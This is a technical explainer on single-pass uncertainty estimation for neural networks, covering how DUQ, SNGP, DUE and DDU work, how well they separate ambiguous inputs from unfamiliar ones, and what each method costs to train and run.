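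For each wrong class, the loss is close to zero when the features are far from that class's centroid, and it rises steeply as they approach it. A kernel value of 0.001 for "dog" adds 0.001 to a cat photograph's loss, while a value of 0.9 would add 2.3. The loss applies only to training examples and doesn't constrain where other inputs land, which is why DUQ adds the gradient penalty.

Gradient descent updates the network's weights and the matrices W_c, but the centroids follow a moving average instead. After a batch with b_c examples of class c, the training code updates a running count N_c and a running sum m_c:

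N_c ← γ N_c + (1 − γ) b_c

m_c ← γ m_c + (1 − γ) Σ W_c f(x_i)

e_c = m_c / N_c

The sum runs over the batch's examples of class c, and γ is usually between 0.99 and 0.999. Suppose γ is 0.99, the running count is 10 and the cat centroid is at (2, 0). If the next batch contains ten cats whose average is (1.8, 0.1), the centroid moves a hundredth of the way towards that average, to (1.998, 0.001). These small steps keep training stable and reduce the effect of the centroids' starting positions.

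If the weights stopped changing, each centroid would settle on the average of its class's vectors, which minimizes the total squared distance to them. While the weights are changing, the loss keeps pushing the centroids further apart, so Van Amersfoort and colleagues add a penalty on large weights to stop this.

A trained DUQ network needs no further fitting. For a new input, it runs once, applies each class's matrix to the features, and returns the largest kernel value. That value is a similarity between 0 and 1 and does not come from a distribution over weights or functions. Van Amersfoort and colleagues describe it as a measure of predictive uncertainty in general and leave to future work a probabilistic version that could make it calibrated. The loss needs a list of classes, so DUQ cannot be used for regression, which predicts a quantity such as blood pressure.

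### What a Gaussian process does with distance

In SNGP and DUE, the Gaussian process puts a probability distribution over the functions that compute the class scores (logits). Each class c has its own function g_c, which maps a feature vector h to a score. In the simplest case, before any data arrive, g_c(h) has mean 0 and variance 1 at every h, and the scores at two feature vectors h and h′ have correlation exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2). A class's scores for two inputs are therefore nearly equal when their features are very close and nearly uncorrelated when their features are far apart.

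Training examples narrow this distribution. When the targets are noisy numbers, the result has an exact formula:

mean(x) = k*ᵀ (K + τI)⁻¹ y

variance(x) = 1 − k*ᵀ (K + τI)⁻¹ k*

Here k* lists the kernel values between the new input x and each training example, K holds the kernel values between the training examples, y lists their targets, I is the identity matrix and τ is the variance of the noise. With one training example, a target of 1 and τ = 0.1, the mean is k/1.1 and the variance is 1 − k²/1.1:

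| Distance from the training example | Kernel value k | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

As x moves away from the training data, every entry of k* shrinks towards zero and the other terms in the formulas stay the same. The mean therefore returns to 0 and the variance to 1, their values before any data. When every class has a score of 0, softmax gives all classes the same probability, which is the best prediction for unfamiliar inputs under the worst-case argument behind SNGP.

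These formulas are hard to use in a classifier for two reasons. They require inverting a matrix with a row and a column for each training example, and doubling the data multiplies the computation by eight. They also assume the targets are noisy numbers, but a classifier learns from class labels, for which no exact formula exists.

### SNGP: a Gaussian process made of random cosines

Liu and colleagues wanted SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process) to be a method that engineers could add to existing training code with two changes: spectral normalisation in the hidden layers and a Gaussian process in place of the output layer. In their longer 2022 paper, they stress that they wanted a simple baseline that makes a network distance-aware, rather than another way to approximate the exact Gaussian process. They recommend combining several SNGP networks into an ensemble when there is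 enough compute.

To avoid the large matrix, SNGP passes the features h through a layer of D random cosines, known as random Fourier features:

φ(h) = √(2/D) · cos(Wh + b)

SNGP draws the entries of W once from a normal distribution and those of b once uniformly between 0 and 2π, then keeps them fixed during training. The dot product φ(h)ᵀφ(h′) approximates the kernel exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2).

This works because of a rule for multiplying cosines. For one random row w of W and its offset b,

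2 cos(w·h + b) cos(w·h′ + b) = cos(w·(h − h′)) + cos(w·(h + h′) + 2b)

The term that contains b averages to zero over many random offsets, and the average of cos(w·(h − h′)) over normally distributed w is exactly the kernel. When h and h′ are close, their cosines are nearly equal, so the products are mostly positive and add up, but when they are far apart, the products take both signs and cancel. With the 1,024 cosines that Liu and colleagues use for images, the estimate of a kernel value of 0 is typically off by no more than about 0.03.

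Each class score is a weighted sum of the cosines, g_c(x) = φ(x)ᵀβ_c. In the new layer, training adjusts only the weights β_c. This linear model, with 1,024 weights per class, replaces the Gaussian process. The network trains with the usual cross-entropy loss plus a small penalty on β_c, which comes from the prior.

### Where SNGP's variance comes from

Ordinary training delivers one value of β_c, while a variance requires a distribution. SNGP uses the Laplace approximation, which fits a bell curve centred on the trained weights. The width of the curve depends on how sharply the loss rises around them. If the loss rises steeply in some direction, the data have pinned the weights down in that direction, and if it is almost flat, many other values would have served as well. For SNGP, the inverse of the covariance matrix Σ_c is

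Σ_c⁻¹ = I + Σ_i p_ic (1 − p_ic) φ_i φ_iᵀ

where i runs over the training examples, φ_i is the cosine vector of example i, and p_ic is the probability that the trained network gives class c for that example. The training code adds up this sum during the last pass through the data and then inverts a single matrix per class, with 1,024 rows however many examples there are. Strictly, one should freeze the features during that last pass, but Liu and colleagues found that skipping this step made no significant difference, probably because the features have settled by then.

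At test time, the variance of a class score is

var_c(x) = φ(x)ᵀ Σ_c φ(x)

Suppose that 100 training examples share one cosine vector and the network gives each of them a probability of 0.9 for class c. Each adds 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 in that direction, so with the 1 from the identity matrix the total is 10. A test input with the same cosine vector has a variance of 1/10. A test input far from all training examples has a cosine vector almost perpendicular to theirs, so the training examples add almost nothing in its direction and the variance stays close to 1.

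Because of the factor p(1 − p), the same amount of data leaves a higher variance where the network is confident than where the classes overlap. If the network gives the 100 examples a probability of 0.99, the variance at that point is 0.50, but if it gives them 0.5, the variance is only 0.04. When the softmax probability is already close to 1, the score could be a good deal higher or lower without changing the probability much, so the label carries little information about the score.

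### From mean and variance to a prediction

SNGP gives a mean and a variance for every class score. To turn these into class probabilities, Liu and colleagues (2020) draw ten random sets of scores from the corresponding normal distributions, apply softmax to each set and average the results. This needs far less computation than ten dropout runs because the network runs only once.

The 2022 paper uses a formula instead, the mean-field approximation:

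p(y | x) = softmax(g(x) / √(1 + (π/8) · var(x)))

A larger variance shrinks the scores, which makes the probabilities more even. Liu and colleagues found that the formula and sampling performed about equally well, and they prefer the formula because it also suits devices where sampling is awkward. Gillis and Trappenberg point out that a method that only evaluates a formula provides only its built-in uncertainty measure. Mutual information, for example, requires sampling.

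With the basic kernel, the variance alone changes the prediction only slightly. Scores of 2 and 0 with no variance give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. With a variance of 1, the maximum for this kernel, the divisor is 1.18 and the larger probability falls only to 0.84. Far from the data, most of the flattening comes from the scores returning to 0. The 2022 version adds a kernel amplitude, a factor that raises the maximum variance. With a variance of 20, the larger probability would fall to 0.66. Liu and colleagues fit the amplitude on held-out familiar data. It mainly affects calibration and hardly affects OOD detection, probably because multiplying every variance by the same factor doesn't change the order of the inputs.

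For OOD detection, the 2020 paper uses neither the variance nor the entropy but a third score, the Dempster–Shafer metric:

u(x) = C / (C + Σ_c exp(g_c(x)))

where C is the number of classes. Softmax depends only on the differences between the scores, so scores of 2 and 0 and scores of 6 and 4 both give a probability of 0.88. The Dempster–Shafer metric is 0.19 for scores of 2 and 0 but 0.004 for scores of 6 and 4, and it is 0.5 when all scores are 0. It therefore makes use of the overall size of the scores, which in a distance-aware model reflects how close the input is to the training data.

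SNGP can compute its uncertainty from the class probabilities or from the variance of the class scores, and the choice affects what it detects. In Liu and colleagues' plots of problems with two input dimensions, the uncertainty computed from the probabilities followed the boundary between the classes more closely. They suggested that the variance might be better for calibration and OOD detection, but left the comparison for later work.

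They also tested the two changes separately on the two moons. With spectral normalisation and an ordinary output layer, the network was still confident far from the data. With a Gaussian process layer and no spectral normalisation, its uncertainty still depended heavily on the distance from the class boundary, probably because of feature collapse. The full SNGP, built on a 12-layer network, produced an uncertainty map much like that of an exact Gaussian process applied directly to the two coordinates.

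### DUE: a few learned points in place of the training set

DUE (deterministic uncertainty estimation) is a form of deep kernel learning, an older approach that applies a Gaussian process to a neural network's features and trains both together. Earlier versions matched the accuracy of softmax classifiers but estimated uncertainty poorly. In the DUE paper, van Amersfoort and colleagues attributed this to feature collapse and added residual connections and spectral normalisation to prevent it.

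DUE reduces the computation a Gaussian process needs by using inducing points, a small set of m artificial inputs that stand in for the whole training set. Training moves these points through feature space to wherever they best summarise the data. The computation then grows with m² times the number of training examples, while the exact method's grows with the cube of that number. With 50,000 images and ten inducing points, that is about 5 million steps instead of 125 trillion. Ten points are enough on CIFAR-10 because a trained classifier groups its features into one cluster for each of the ten classes.

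At each inducing point, the model keeps a bell curve for the value of the class score there. Write μ for the means of these curves, S for their covariance, K_Z for the kernel values between the inducing points and k_Z for those between x and the inducing points. If the score has a mean of 0 before training, then

mean(x) = aᵀμ and variance(x) = k(x, x) − aᵀ(K_Z − S)a, with a = K_Z⁻¹k_Z

With one inducing point and a kernel that is 1 at distance zero, the variance is 1 − k²(1 − S). Suppose training has reduced S to 0.05. At the inducing point, the variance is 0.05. At a distance of two length scales, k² is 0.018 and the variance is 0.98. Even if unlimited data reduced S to zero, the variance there would still be 0.98.

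Training starts by passing a random subset of the training data through the network. The k-means algorithm, which groups points into a given number of clusters, sorts the resulting features into m clusters, and their centres become the first inducing points. The average distance between the features becomes the first length scale. For each batch, the training code then applies spectral normalisation, computes the Gaussian process's predictions, and takes a gradient step that updates the network and the Gaussian process together. The quantity it maximises is

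ELBO = (expected log-probability of the labels) − KL(q ‖ p)

DUE's training objective has two parts. The first rewards fitting the labels, and the second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the learned distribution q at the inducing points is from the prior distribution p. Earlier deep kernel methods needed pretraining with a softmax output, and one of them reduced the features to 25 numbers, which increased the risk of feature collapse. DUE trains from scratch and uses all 640 features of its Wide ResNet.

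For classification, the score is the predictive entropy of the class probabilities. DUE also works for regression, where the variance can serve as the score. Van Amersfoort and colleagues used DUE to predict how much a person would benefit from a treatment. The network receives the person's data twice, once marked "treated" and once "untreated". The difference between the predicted outcomes is the expected benefit, and the variance of that difference is the uncertainty. If the training data contain no similar people who received the treatment, the variance should be high and the case should go to an expert. On about 750 records from an infant health programme, referring the most uncertain tenth of cases to an expert left an average error of 0.48 on the rest, compared with 0.91 for random referrals.

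### Random cosines or inducing points?

Van Amersfoort and colleagues object to SNGP's random cosines because a linear model with a fixed number of weights eventually becomes certain everywhere as training data grows. Cosines don't decay with distance, so the cosine vector of a faraway input overlaps slightly with those of the training examples, where the true kernel would be almost zero. Each training example therefore wrongly lowers the variance of the faraway input's score a little. A thousand examples have little effect, but a million can determine all 1,024 weights so precisely that no input has a high variance.

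The DUE paper tested SNGP and DUE on a regression problem with one input dimension and a gap in the training data between −3 and 3. Trained on 1,000 examples, SNGP was suitably uncertain in the gap, but trained on a million examples from the same distribution, it was as certain there as on the data. DUE's uncertainty in the gap was similar for both sizes. DUE uses inducing points, which leave the kernel itself unchanged and make the approximation exact once there are as many of them as training examples. SNGP approximates the kernel with random cosines, which become exact only in the limit of infinitely many.

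In the 2022 paper, Liu and colleagues ran the same kind of one-dimensional problem and found a fault in the inducing-point method. The model's mean depended on where the inducing points lay, and it did not return to zero in the gap or beyond the ends of the data. They add that a more modern version of the inducing-point method may fix this. The random cosines followed the exact Gaussian process, apart from some periodic ripples. The inducing-point fault would matter for classification, because DUE uses entropy as its score, and entropy stays low wherever one class has a much higher mean than the others.

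## Why can DUQ and SNGP not tell ambiguity from unfamiliarity, and does a second score fix it?

A digit classifier should be uncertain about both a digit that could be a 1 or a 7 and a picture of a shoe, but more training data would help only with the shoe. The DDU paper (Mukhoti et al., preprint 2021, conference version 2023) argues that DUQ and SNGP cannot separate the two cases. Joost van Amersfoort and Yarin Gal co-wrote both this paper and the DUQ paper. To separate the cases, DDU computes two scores from the same forward pass, one for each kind of uncertainty.

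### One distance, two causes

DUQ's score is the largest kernel value, so it depends only on how far the features lie from the nearest centroid. They can lie far from every centroid because they resemble nothing in the training data or because they fall halfway between two classes. The kernel is exp(−d²/(2σ²)), where d is the typical difference per coordinate and σ is the length scale. Suppose σ is 0.1, the value Hofman and colleagues use in their benchmark, and the cat and dog centroids are 0.6 apart.

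| Input | Distance to cat centroid | Distance to dog centroid | Kernel value, cat | Kernel value, dog | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous photograph, midway between the centroids | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Outlier on the far side of the cat centroid | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.011 | almost 0 | 0.011 |

Both inputs score exp(−4.5), or 0.011. The rows differ in the kernel value for "dog", but DUQ's score does not include it. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that they had no formal way to distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty in DUQ.

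The DUQ paper shows that DUQ responds to ambiguity: on two overlapping groups of points, its uncertainty was higher where the groups overlapped. According to the paper, the network places the centroids close together and maps an ambiguous input near both. This placement lowers the loss. With centroids 0.6 apart, an ambiguous photograph at the midpoint adds about 4.5 to the loss whichever label it carries. With centroids about 0.24 apart, both kernel values at the midpoint are 0.5, which matches the even odds of the two labels, and the loss falls to 1.4. But an outlier 0.12 beyond the cat centroid then also scores 0.5. Moving the centroids changes the score of an ambiguous input, but an outlier can always have the same score.

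Researchers in 2026 still disagree about what DUQ's score measures. Hofman and colleagues treat it as total uncertainty, while Valdenegro-Toro lists DUQ among the methods that estimate epistemic uncertainty. The arithmetic above supports Hofman and colleagues' reading.

### Can samples from SNGP be split?

SNGP computes both a mean and a variance for each class score, but the mean-field formula merges them into one list of probabilities. No calculation on that list alone can recover how much of its spread came from the variance. The alternative is to sample sets of class scores, keep them separate, and split the entropy as one would for dropout or an ensemble.

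Mukhoti and colleagues accept that sampling could in theory separate ambiguity from unfamiliarity, but object that this requires the covariance between classes, which SNGP does not model. In SNGP, Liu and colleagues do give each class its own independent distribution over output weights. The covariance matters because softmax depends only on differences between class scores, and the variance of a difference depends on the covariance of the two scores.

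Suppose the earlier example, with 100 training examples, one cosine vector and a probability of 0.9, has two classes. The training examples add 9 to the inverse variance of each class score, and SNGP gives each score a variance of 0.1. Treating the scores as independent makes the variance of their difference 0.2. A full Laplace approximation includes the covariance and gives 2/(1 + 2 × 9), or about 0.105. Far from the data, both calculations give 2. With two classes, SNGP therefore overstates the variance of the difference by at most a factor of two, and only near the training data, where the variance is small.

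The size of the variance has a larger effect on the split. The table below assumes two classes whose scores both have a mean of 0, so the averaged prediction is always (0.5, 0.5). The entropies are in nats, for a large number of samples.

| Input | Variance of each class score | Predictive entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar but ambiguous | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.01 |
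| Unfamiliar, basic kernel | 1 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| Unfamiliar, larger kernel amplitude | 20 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Mutual information ranks the unfamiliar input above the ambiguous one. With the basic kernel, however, more than three quarters of the entropy on a wholly unfamiliar input counts as aleatoric. This proportion depends on the kernel amplitude. Liu and colleagues recommend fitting the amplitude on held-out familiar data, but those data don't indicate how entropy on unfamiliar inputs should be split between aleatoric and epistemic.

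Later benchmarks, including *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, split SNGP's samples in this way. DUQ cannot separate ambiguity from unfamiliarity because it defines only one quantity, and SNGP with the mean-field formula has the same problem. SNGP with sampling produces a usable ranking, but its proportions are unreliable. Mukhoti and colleagues drew samples from SNGP in their OOD tests, but used only the entropy of the average.

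SNGP's variance also covers only part of the epistemic uncertainty, because it describes uncertainty about the output weights while holding the features fixed, and another training run might have learned different features. Gillis and Trappenberg make the related point that single-pass methods in general do not represent epistemic uncertainty with several separate peaks, such as those at the different solutions that ensemble members reach.

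### DDU: an ordinary classifier with Gaussians added afterwards

DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty) keeps the softmax layer and cross-entropy loss. It trains a residual network with spectral normalisation, using a limit of 3 in the digit experiments, and makes two small changes to the architecture. When the network halves an image's resolution, the shortcut path averages each two-by-two patch of pixels instead of keeping only the top-left one, as a standard residual network does. DDU also replaces the ReLU with a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by 0.01 instead of setting them to zero. Both changes keep the features sensitive to differences that the standard network would discard.

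After training, the code passes the training set through the network once. For each class c, it computes the mean μ_c of the feature vectors, their covariance matrix Σ_c and the class's share π_c of the examples. These define one Gaussian (bell-shaped) component per class, and the density of a new feature vector z is

q(z) = Σ_c π_c · N(z; μ_c, Σ_c)

where N is the Gaussian density. This step, which statisticians call Gaussian discriminant analysis, involves no gradient descent and needs no OOD examples.

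The density depends on z mainly through the squared Mahalanobis distance, (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (z − μ_c), which measures distance relative to the spread of the class. If a class's features typically vary by 1 in one direction and by 0.1 in another, a step of length 1 counts as 1 in the first direction and as 10 in the second. Kimin Lee and colleagues used this distance in 2018, fitting Gaussians to the features of a trained ResNet with one covariance matrix for all classes. According to Mukhoti and colleagues, Lee's competitive results depended on perturbing the inputs, combining scores from several layers and tuning on held-out OOD data. They suspect these extra steps were needed because nothing constrained the feature space. DDU drops the extra steps, adds the constraint and gives each class its own covariance matrix, which improved OOD detection on every test except the one with house numbers.

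Suppose the cat and dog clusters are centred at (2, 0) and (0, 2), as in the earlier DUQ example. Each cluster contains half the training images and has a standard deviation of 0.5 in both directions. A softmax layer fitted to these clusters gives the following results.

| Input | Features | Softmax probability of "cat" | Softmax entropy | Log density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat photograph | (1.8, 0.1) | almost 1 | 0.00 | −1.2 |
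| Ambiguous photograph | (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.69 | −4.5 |
| Bird photograph | (0.5, −1) | almost 1 | 0.00 | −7.6 |

DDU's scores must be read in order, with density first. Mukhoti and colleagues set the density cut-off from the training data, and a cut-off that 99 per cent of the training images exceed would be about −5.7 here. The bird falls below it, so DDU flags it as unfamiliar and its softmax output should not be trusted. The other two inputs pass, so softmax entropy can be used to tell them apart. It is low for the clear cat and high for the ambiguous photograph. Reading softmax entropy first would have grouped the bird with the clear cat.

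The table also shows that density can reflect ambiguity, since the ambiguous photograph has a much lower density than the clear one. Mukhoti and colleagues observed on real digits that the densities of clear and ambiguous images overlap, so the softmax layer has to separate those two groups.

### Why the same Gaussians should not do both jobs

The fitted Gaussians also imply class probabilities. Dividing each class's share of q(z) by the total gives the probability of that class, so one could drop the softmax layer and read both scores from the mixture. Mukhoti and colleagues argue that this would make at least one of the scores worse, because the two scores call for different optimal fits. Class probabilities are best when the model maximises log q(c | z), the probability of the labels given the features. A density estimate is best when it maximises log q(z), the probability of the features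 themselves. Fitting one Gaussian per class in the usual way maximises the sum,

log q(c, z) = log q(c | z) + log q(z)

and at the maximum of the sum, any change that improves one term slightly makes the other worse, unless both happen to peak at the same place.

Ambiguity causes the conflict because the Gaussians of two classes must overlap broadly to give even odds across a wide zone between them, but must be narrow to describe where the features lie. Mukhoti and colleagues illustrate this with three classes of points in a plane and 4 per cent wrong labels. Fitting the model for the labels alone gave an average loss of 0.179 on the labels and 5.30 on the positions of the points, while fitting one Gaussian per class in the usual way gave 0.217 and 4.76. The first fit was therefore better on the labels and the second on the positions. The second fit was also nearly certain about an ambiguous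 point to which the first had given high entropy.

Both terms can be optimal at once when the classes form perfectly separate clusters, but then there is no ambiguity to measure. On CIFAR-10, a fairly clean dataset, a Wide ResNet classified about equally well with either set of probabilities (95.9 and 96.0 per cent), but its calibration error was 4.1 per cent with the Gaussians and 2.2 per cent with the softmax layer. Keeping the layers separate also lets engineers recalibrate the softmax output by temperature scaling, which divides all class scores by one fitted number, without changing the density.

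### Why softmax entropy is unreliable on unfamiliar inputs

If a network's softmax entropy were always high on unfamiliar inputs, the density score would be unnecessary. Mukhoti and colleagues prove that this cannot be true of every network if ensembles work as intended. Suppose an ensemble's mutual information is higher for input x₁ than for input x₂ by more than δ, and its predictive entropies for the two inputs differ by at most ε. Then some members of the ensemble have a softmax entropy that is lower for x₁ than for x₂ by more than δ − ε.

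The proof uses the entropy decomposition, in which the members' average entropy equals predictive entropy minus mutual information. This average must therefore be lower for x₁ than for x₂ by more than δ − ε, so at least one member's entropy must also be lower by more than that.

Suppose two networks predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) for a bird, and both predict (0.5, 0.5) for an ambiguous cat. Their average prediction is (0.5, 0.5) for both inputs, so the predictive entropy is the same, but only the bird has nonzero mutual information. Each network on its own gives the bird an entropy of 0.325 and the cat 0.693, so anyone using just one of them would conclude that the bird was the safer prediction. Ensembles are useful here because they can reveal confident predictions that contradict each other, which a single network cannot do.

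The result assumes that the two predictive entropies are close, and it guarantees only that some members get the order wrong. If the unfamiliar input has much higher predictive entropy, every member may still rank the pair correctly. How often members get the order wrong has to be measured. Mukhoti and colleagues trained 30 Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 and ran them on photographs of house numbers. The distribution of softmax entropy varied considerably between networks, although the architecture and the data were the same. In a one-dimensional problem with a gap in the training data, five networks all had high entropy where the labels were mixed, but in the gap their entropies ranged from low to high.

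### Dirty-MNIST

Most benchmarks would not reveal this confusion between ambiguity and unfamiliarity. Mukhoti and colleagues note that predictive entropy measures either kind of uncertainty well when the other is known to be low. MNIST and CIFAR-10 contain few ambiguous images, so high entropy usually means an unfamiliar input. Only two of the ten well-known OOD detection papers they reviewed had tried mutual information.

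They therefore built Dirty-MNIST, whose training set mixes 60,000 ordinary MNIST digits with 60,000 ambiguous ones. They made the ambiguous digits with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into short codes and reconstructs images from codes. They blended the codes of two different digits and reconstructed an image from the blend. Each blended image received several labels drawn at random from the class probabilities of an ensemble of digit classifiers, so an image halfway between a 3 and an 8 has some labels of each kind.

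Mukhoti and colleagues discarded images on which the ensemble's mutual information was high, in order to remove blends that looked like no digit. The remaining ambiguous digits are therefore ones on which the members of that ensemble agreed. The experiments used freshly trained networks, but the filter makes it easier for a new ensemble's mutual information to separate ambiguity from ignorance than it would be on ambiguous images from the real world.

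The ResNet-18's softmax entropy separated Dirty-MNIST digits from clothing pictures with an AUROC of only 0.83, because many clothing pictures had the same entropy as ambiguous digits. The same network's feature density gave an AUROC of 0.999.

### Active learning with and without ambiguous images

Active learning tests the separation more directly, since confusing the two kinds of uncertainty wastes labels. Mukhoti and colleagues started with 20 labelled digits, had each method choose five more per round, and retrained the network after every round until it had 300. The ensembles consisted of three networks. On ordinary MNIST, the number of labels needed for 90 per cent test accuracy was:

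| Score used to choose images | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| Softmax entropy of one network | 245 |
| Predictive entropy of the ensemble | 185 |
| DDU feature density | 160 |
| Mutual information of the ensemble | 155 |

DDU needed almost as few labels as the ensemble's mutual information, with a third of the training. On CIFAR-10, as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images in steps of 500, DDU again clearly beat softmax entropy and was competitive with the ensemble.

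The harder test used a pool of 1,000 ordinary digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones, with accuracy measured on ordinary digits. DDU reached 70 per cent with 240 labels, while the network that chose by softmax entropy peaked at about 50 per cent. DDU and the ensemble's mutual information also did much better than SNGP, DUQ and the feature density of a VGG-16 network, and DDU did better than the ensemble's predictive entropy. The gap widened as the training set grew.

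This is the best evidence for the claim that DUQ and SNGP cannot tell ambiguity from unfamiliarity, but it tests only the scores those methods normally report. In their OOD experiments, Mukhoti and colleagues scored SNGP by the entropy of its averaged samples, which combines the two kinds of uncertainty. If they used the same score here, the result is little evidence of how SNGP's mutual information would have done. The pool's ratio of 60 ambiguous images to each ordinary digit is also extreme. A random choice of 220 images would include about four ordinary digits, so the test favors scores that avoid ambiguous images over scores that select them.

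The density score has a numerical problem when labels are scarce. ResNet-18 has 512 features, and a covariance matrix of that size cannot be inverted unless it is estimated from at least 513 examples. With 300 labels across ten digits, each class has about 30. Any implementation therefore has to add a small constant to the matrix before inverting it, and the ranking of images then depends partly on that constant. The score worked in these experiments, but Gaussians fitted to so few points describe density only crudely.

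The same problem weakens the evidence that density behaves like epistemic uncertainty as the training set grows. On Dirty-MNIST, the average log density on test images rose from about −2.7 × 10¹⁴ after training on 1 per cent of the data to −7.9 × 10¹³ after 2 per cent and −1,279 after 10 per cent. The first two subsets have about 120 and 240 images per class, too few to invert each class's covariance matrix, while the third has about 1,200. Most of the rise therefore probably reflects the matrices becoming invertible. The CIFAR-10 figures are more convincing. The average log density was −1,715 with a tenth of the data, or about 500 images per class, just short of the 513 needed. It rose to −1,290 with a fifth of the data, or about 1,000 images per class, and to −325 with all of it. The last increase cannot come from the matrices becoming invertible, because a fifth of the data was already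 enough for that.

### What the two scores leave out

DDU's two scores are on different scales. Softmax entropy runs from 0 to the logarithm of the number of classes, while a log density can be any number and depends on the units of the features. Multiplying all 512 features by 10 would lower every log density by about 1,179 without changing any prediction or the ranking of inputs by density. We can therefore rank inputs by density, but we cannot say that an input's uncertainty is, for example, two thirds epistemic and one third aleatoric.

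For the same reason, DDU's two scores do not add up to a total. Mutual information and average entropy sum to predictive entropy, which is a natural score for deciding when to decline an input. DDU has no such total, and Hofman and colleagues use softmax entropy instead when they test it on selective prediction. In the example above, a threshold on softmax entropy would keep the bird, whose entropy is almost zero, and reject the ambiguous cat. Using DDU to decline inputs properly requires two thresholds, or a rule for weighing density against entropy, that someone has to choose for each application.

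DDU gives no meaningful aleatoric score for an unfamiliar input, and Mukhoti and colleagues argue that none exists. Aleatoric uncertainty describes how the labels of an input vary, written as p(y | x) = p(x, y)/p(x). If x never occurs in the population that the training data came from, p(x) is zero and the ratio is undefined. A network trained on cats and dogs still gives an image of a bird a softmax entropy, but there is no true proportion of cats and dogs among birds for it to match. The same holds for the average entropy of an ensemble's members, which Mukhoti and colleagues label aleatoric only for familiar inputs.

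## How much computation does a single pass save?

On small problems, a single-pass method avoids nearly all the extra test-time computation of an ensemble or repeated dropout runs. The saving is smaller during training and on larger problems. DUQ is slow to train, and with 1,000 classes the matrices that DUQ, SNGP and DDU store for each class can take far more memory than the ensemble the method replaces.

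In the table below, P is the number of weights in one network, C the number of classes and d the number of features. Each DUQ centroid has n numbers, and SNGP uses D random cosines. Training is measured relative to one ordinary network. The last two columns leave out small terms such as DDU's class means.

| Method | Training | Numbers stored | Work per input at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of M networks | M | M · P | M passes |
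| Dropout with T passes | 1 | P | T passes |
| DUQ | about 4 | P + C · n · d | 1 pass + C · n · d |
| SNGP | just over 1 | P + C · D² | 1 pass + C · D² |
| DDU | just over 1 | P + C · d² | 1 pass + C · d² |

The members of a deep ensemble share nothing, so training, storage and test-time computation all grow with the number of members, M. Monte Carlo dropout trains and stores one network, and all its extra computation happens at test time.

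The gradient penalty made DUQ's training take 3.8 times as long in van Amersfoort and colleagues' experiments, so training one DUQ network takes about as long as training an ensemble of four networks. The term C · n · d is the number of parameters in DUQ's class matrices.

SNGP and DDU use spectral normalisation, whose power iteration adds less than 1 per cent to a training step with batches of 128. SNGP computes and inverts its covariance matrices only once, at the end of training.

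DDU's extra run over the training set computes no gradients. Training on an image takes about as much arithmetic as three forward passes, because the backward pass takes about twice as much as the forward one. After 200 training epochs (passes through the data), the extra run adds less than 0.2 per cent to the arithmetic of training.

### Training time

Hofman and colleagues trained each model on a single GPU. On CIFAR-10, training took about 30 minutes for a single model and about 5 hours for an ensemble-based one. On ImageNet, it took about 3 and 25 hours. Their ensembles have ten members, so the tenfold difference on CIFAR-10 is expected. The ImageNet ratio is closer to eight, but that discrepancy means little because the times are rough and the experiments used three types of GPU.

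The ImageNet training times are also unusually short because Hofman and colleagues only fine-tuned an already trained ResNet-50 for 20 epochs. Ensemble members normally start from different random weights, but here all ten start from the same trained weights and differ only because of randomness in the fine-tuning.

Other researchers instead use a smaller ensemble or leave it out. Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, needed almost 48 hours for an ensemble of ten ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10, and left ensembles out of their ImageNet comparison because of the computation required. Mukhoti and colleagues used five networks on CIFAR-10 but three on ImageNet. Large-scale studies therefore often compare single-pass methods with ensembles that are smaller or less varied than they could be.

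Active learning multiplies the training time because every round retrains the model. In Mukhoti and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, DDU needed 39 training runs and an ensemble of three models needed 117.

Ensemble members train independently, so ten GPUs can train ten members in the time one GPU takes to train one, though the total GPU hours stay the same. Training the members one after another on a single GPU takes longer but needs little more memory than training one network. In Wilson and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs, peak memory was 14.2 GB for the ensemble of ten and 11.4 GB for dropout.

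### Time per prediction

The 2020 SNGP paper timed the main methods on a Wide ResNet for small photographs and on BERT, a language model, for sorting chatbot requests into 150 types. CIFAR-100 is a collection like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. Times are in milliseconds per input.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Chatbot requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 3.91 | 5.20 | 10.42 |
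| DUQ | 8.68 | 6.51 | 15.60 |
| SNGP | 6.25 | 6.94 | 17.36 |
| Dropout, 10 passes | 27.10 | 46.79 | 85.62 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 38.10 | 42.06 | 84.46 |

SNGP was about six times as fast as the ensemble on photographs and five times as fast on chatbot requests. Its advantage over an ensemble of five networks would be roughly half as large.

SNGP took 60 per cent longer than the ordinary network on CIFAR-10, but its extra arithmetic cannot explain the gap. Its cosines and variances add about 11 million multiplications to the roughly 5 billion in one pass through the Wide ResNet. A network with spectral normalisation and an ordinary output layer was also slower, at 5.20 milliseconds, although normalisation needs no arithmetic at test time once the training code has saved the rescaled weights. Much of the gap probably comes from the software and from variation in the timing. The ordinary network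 was a third slower on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, although the two versions differ only in the size of the last layer.

Mukhoti and colleagues timed DDU on semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel of an image and needs a large network. A single ordinary network took 275 milliseconds per image, DDU 264, an ensemble of three 876, and dropout with five passes 1,577. DDU does everything the ordinary network does, so the 4 per cent difference must be timing variation. They describe the figures as forward-pass times, so the figures may leave out DDU's density calculation. They conclude that dropout and ensembles are infeasible for segmentation in real applications, and a delay of 1.6 seconds per image would be too long for driving a car.

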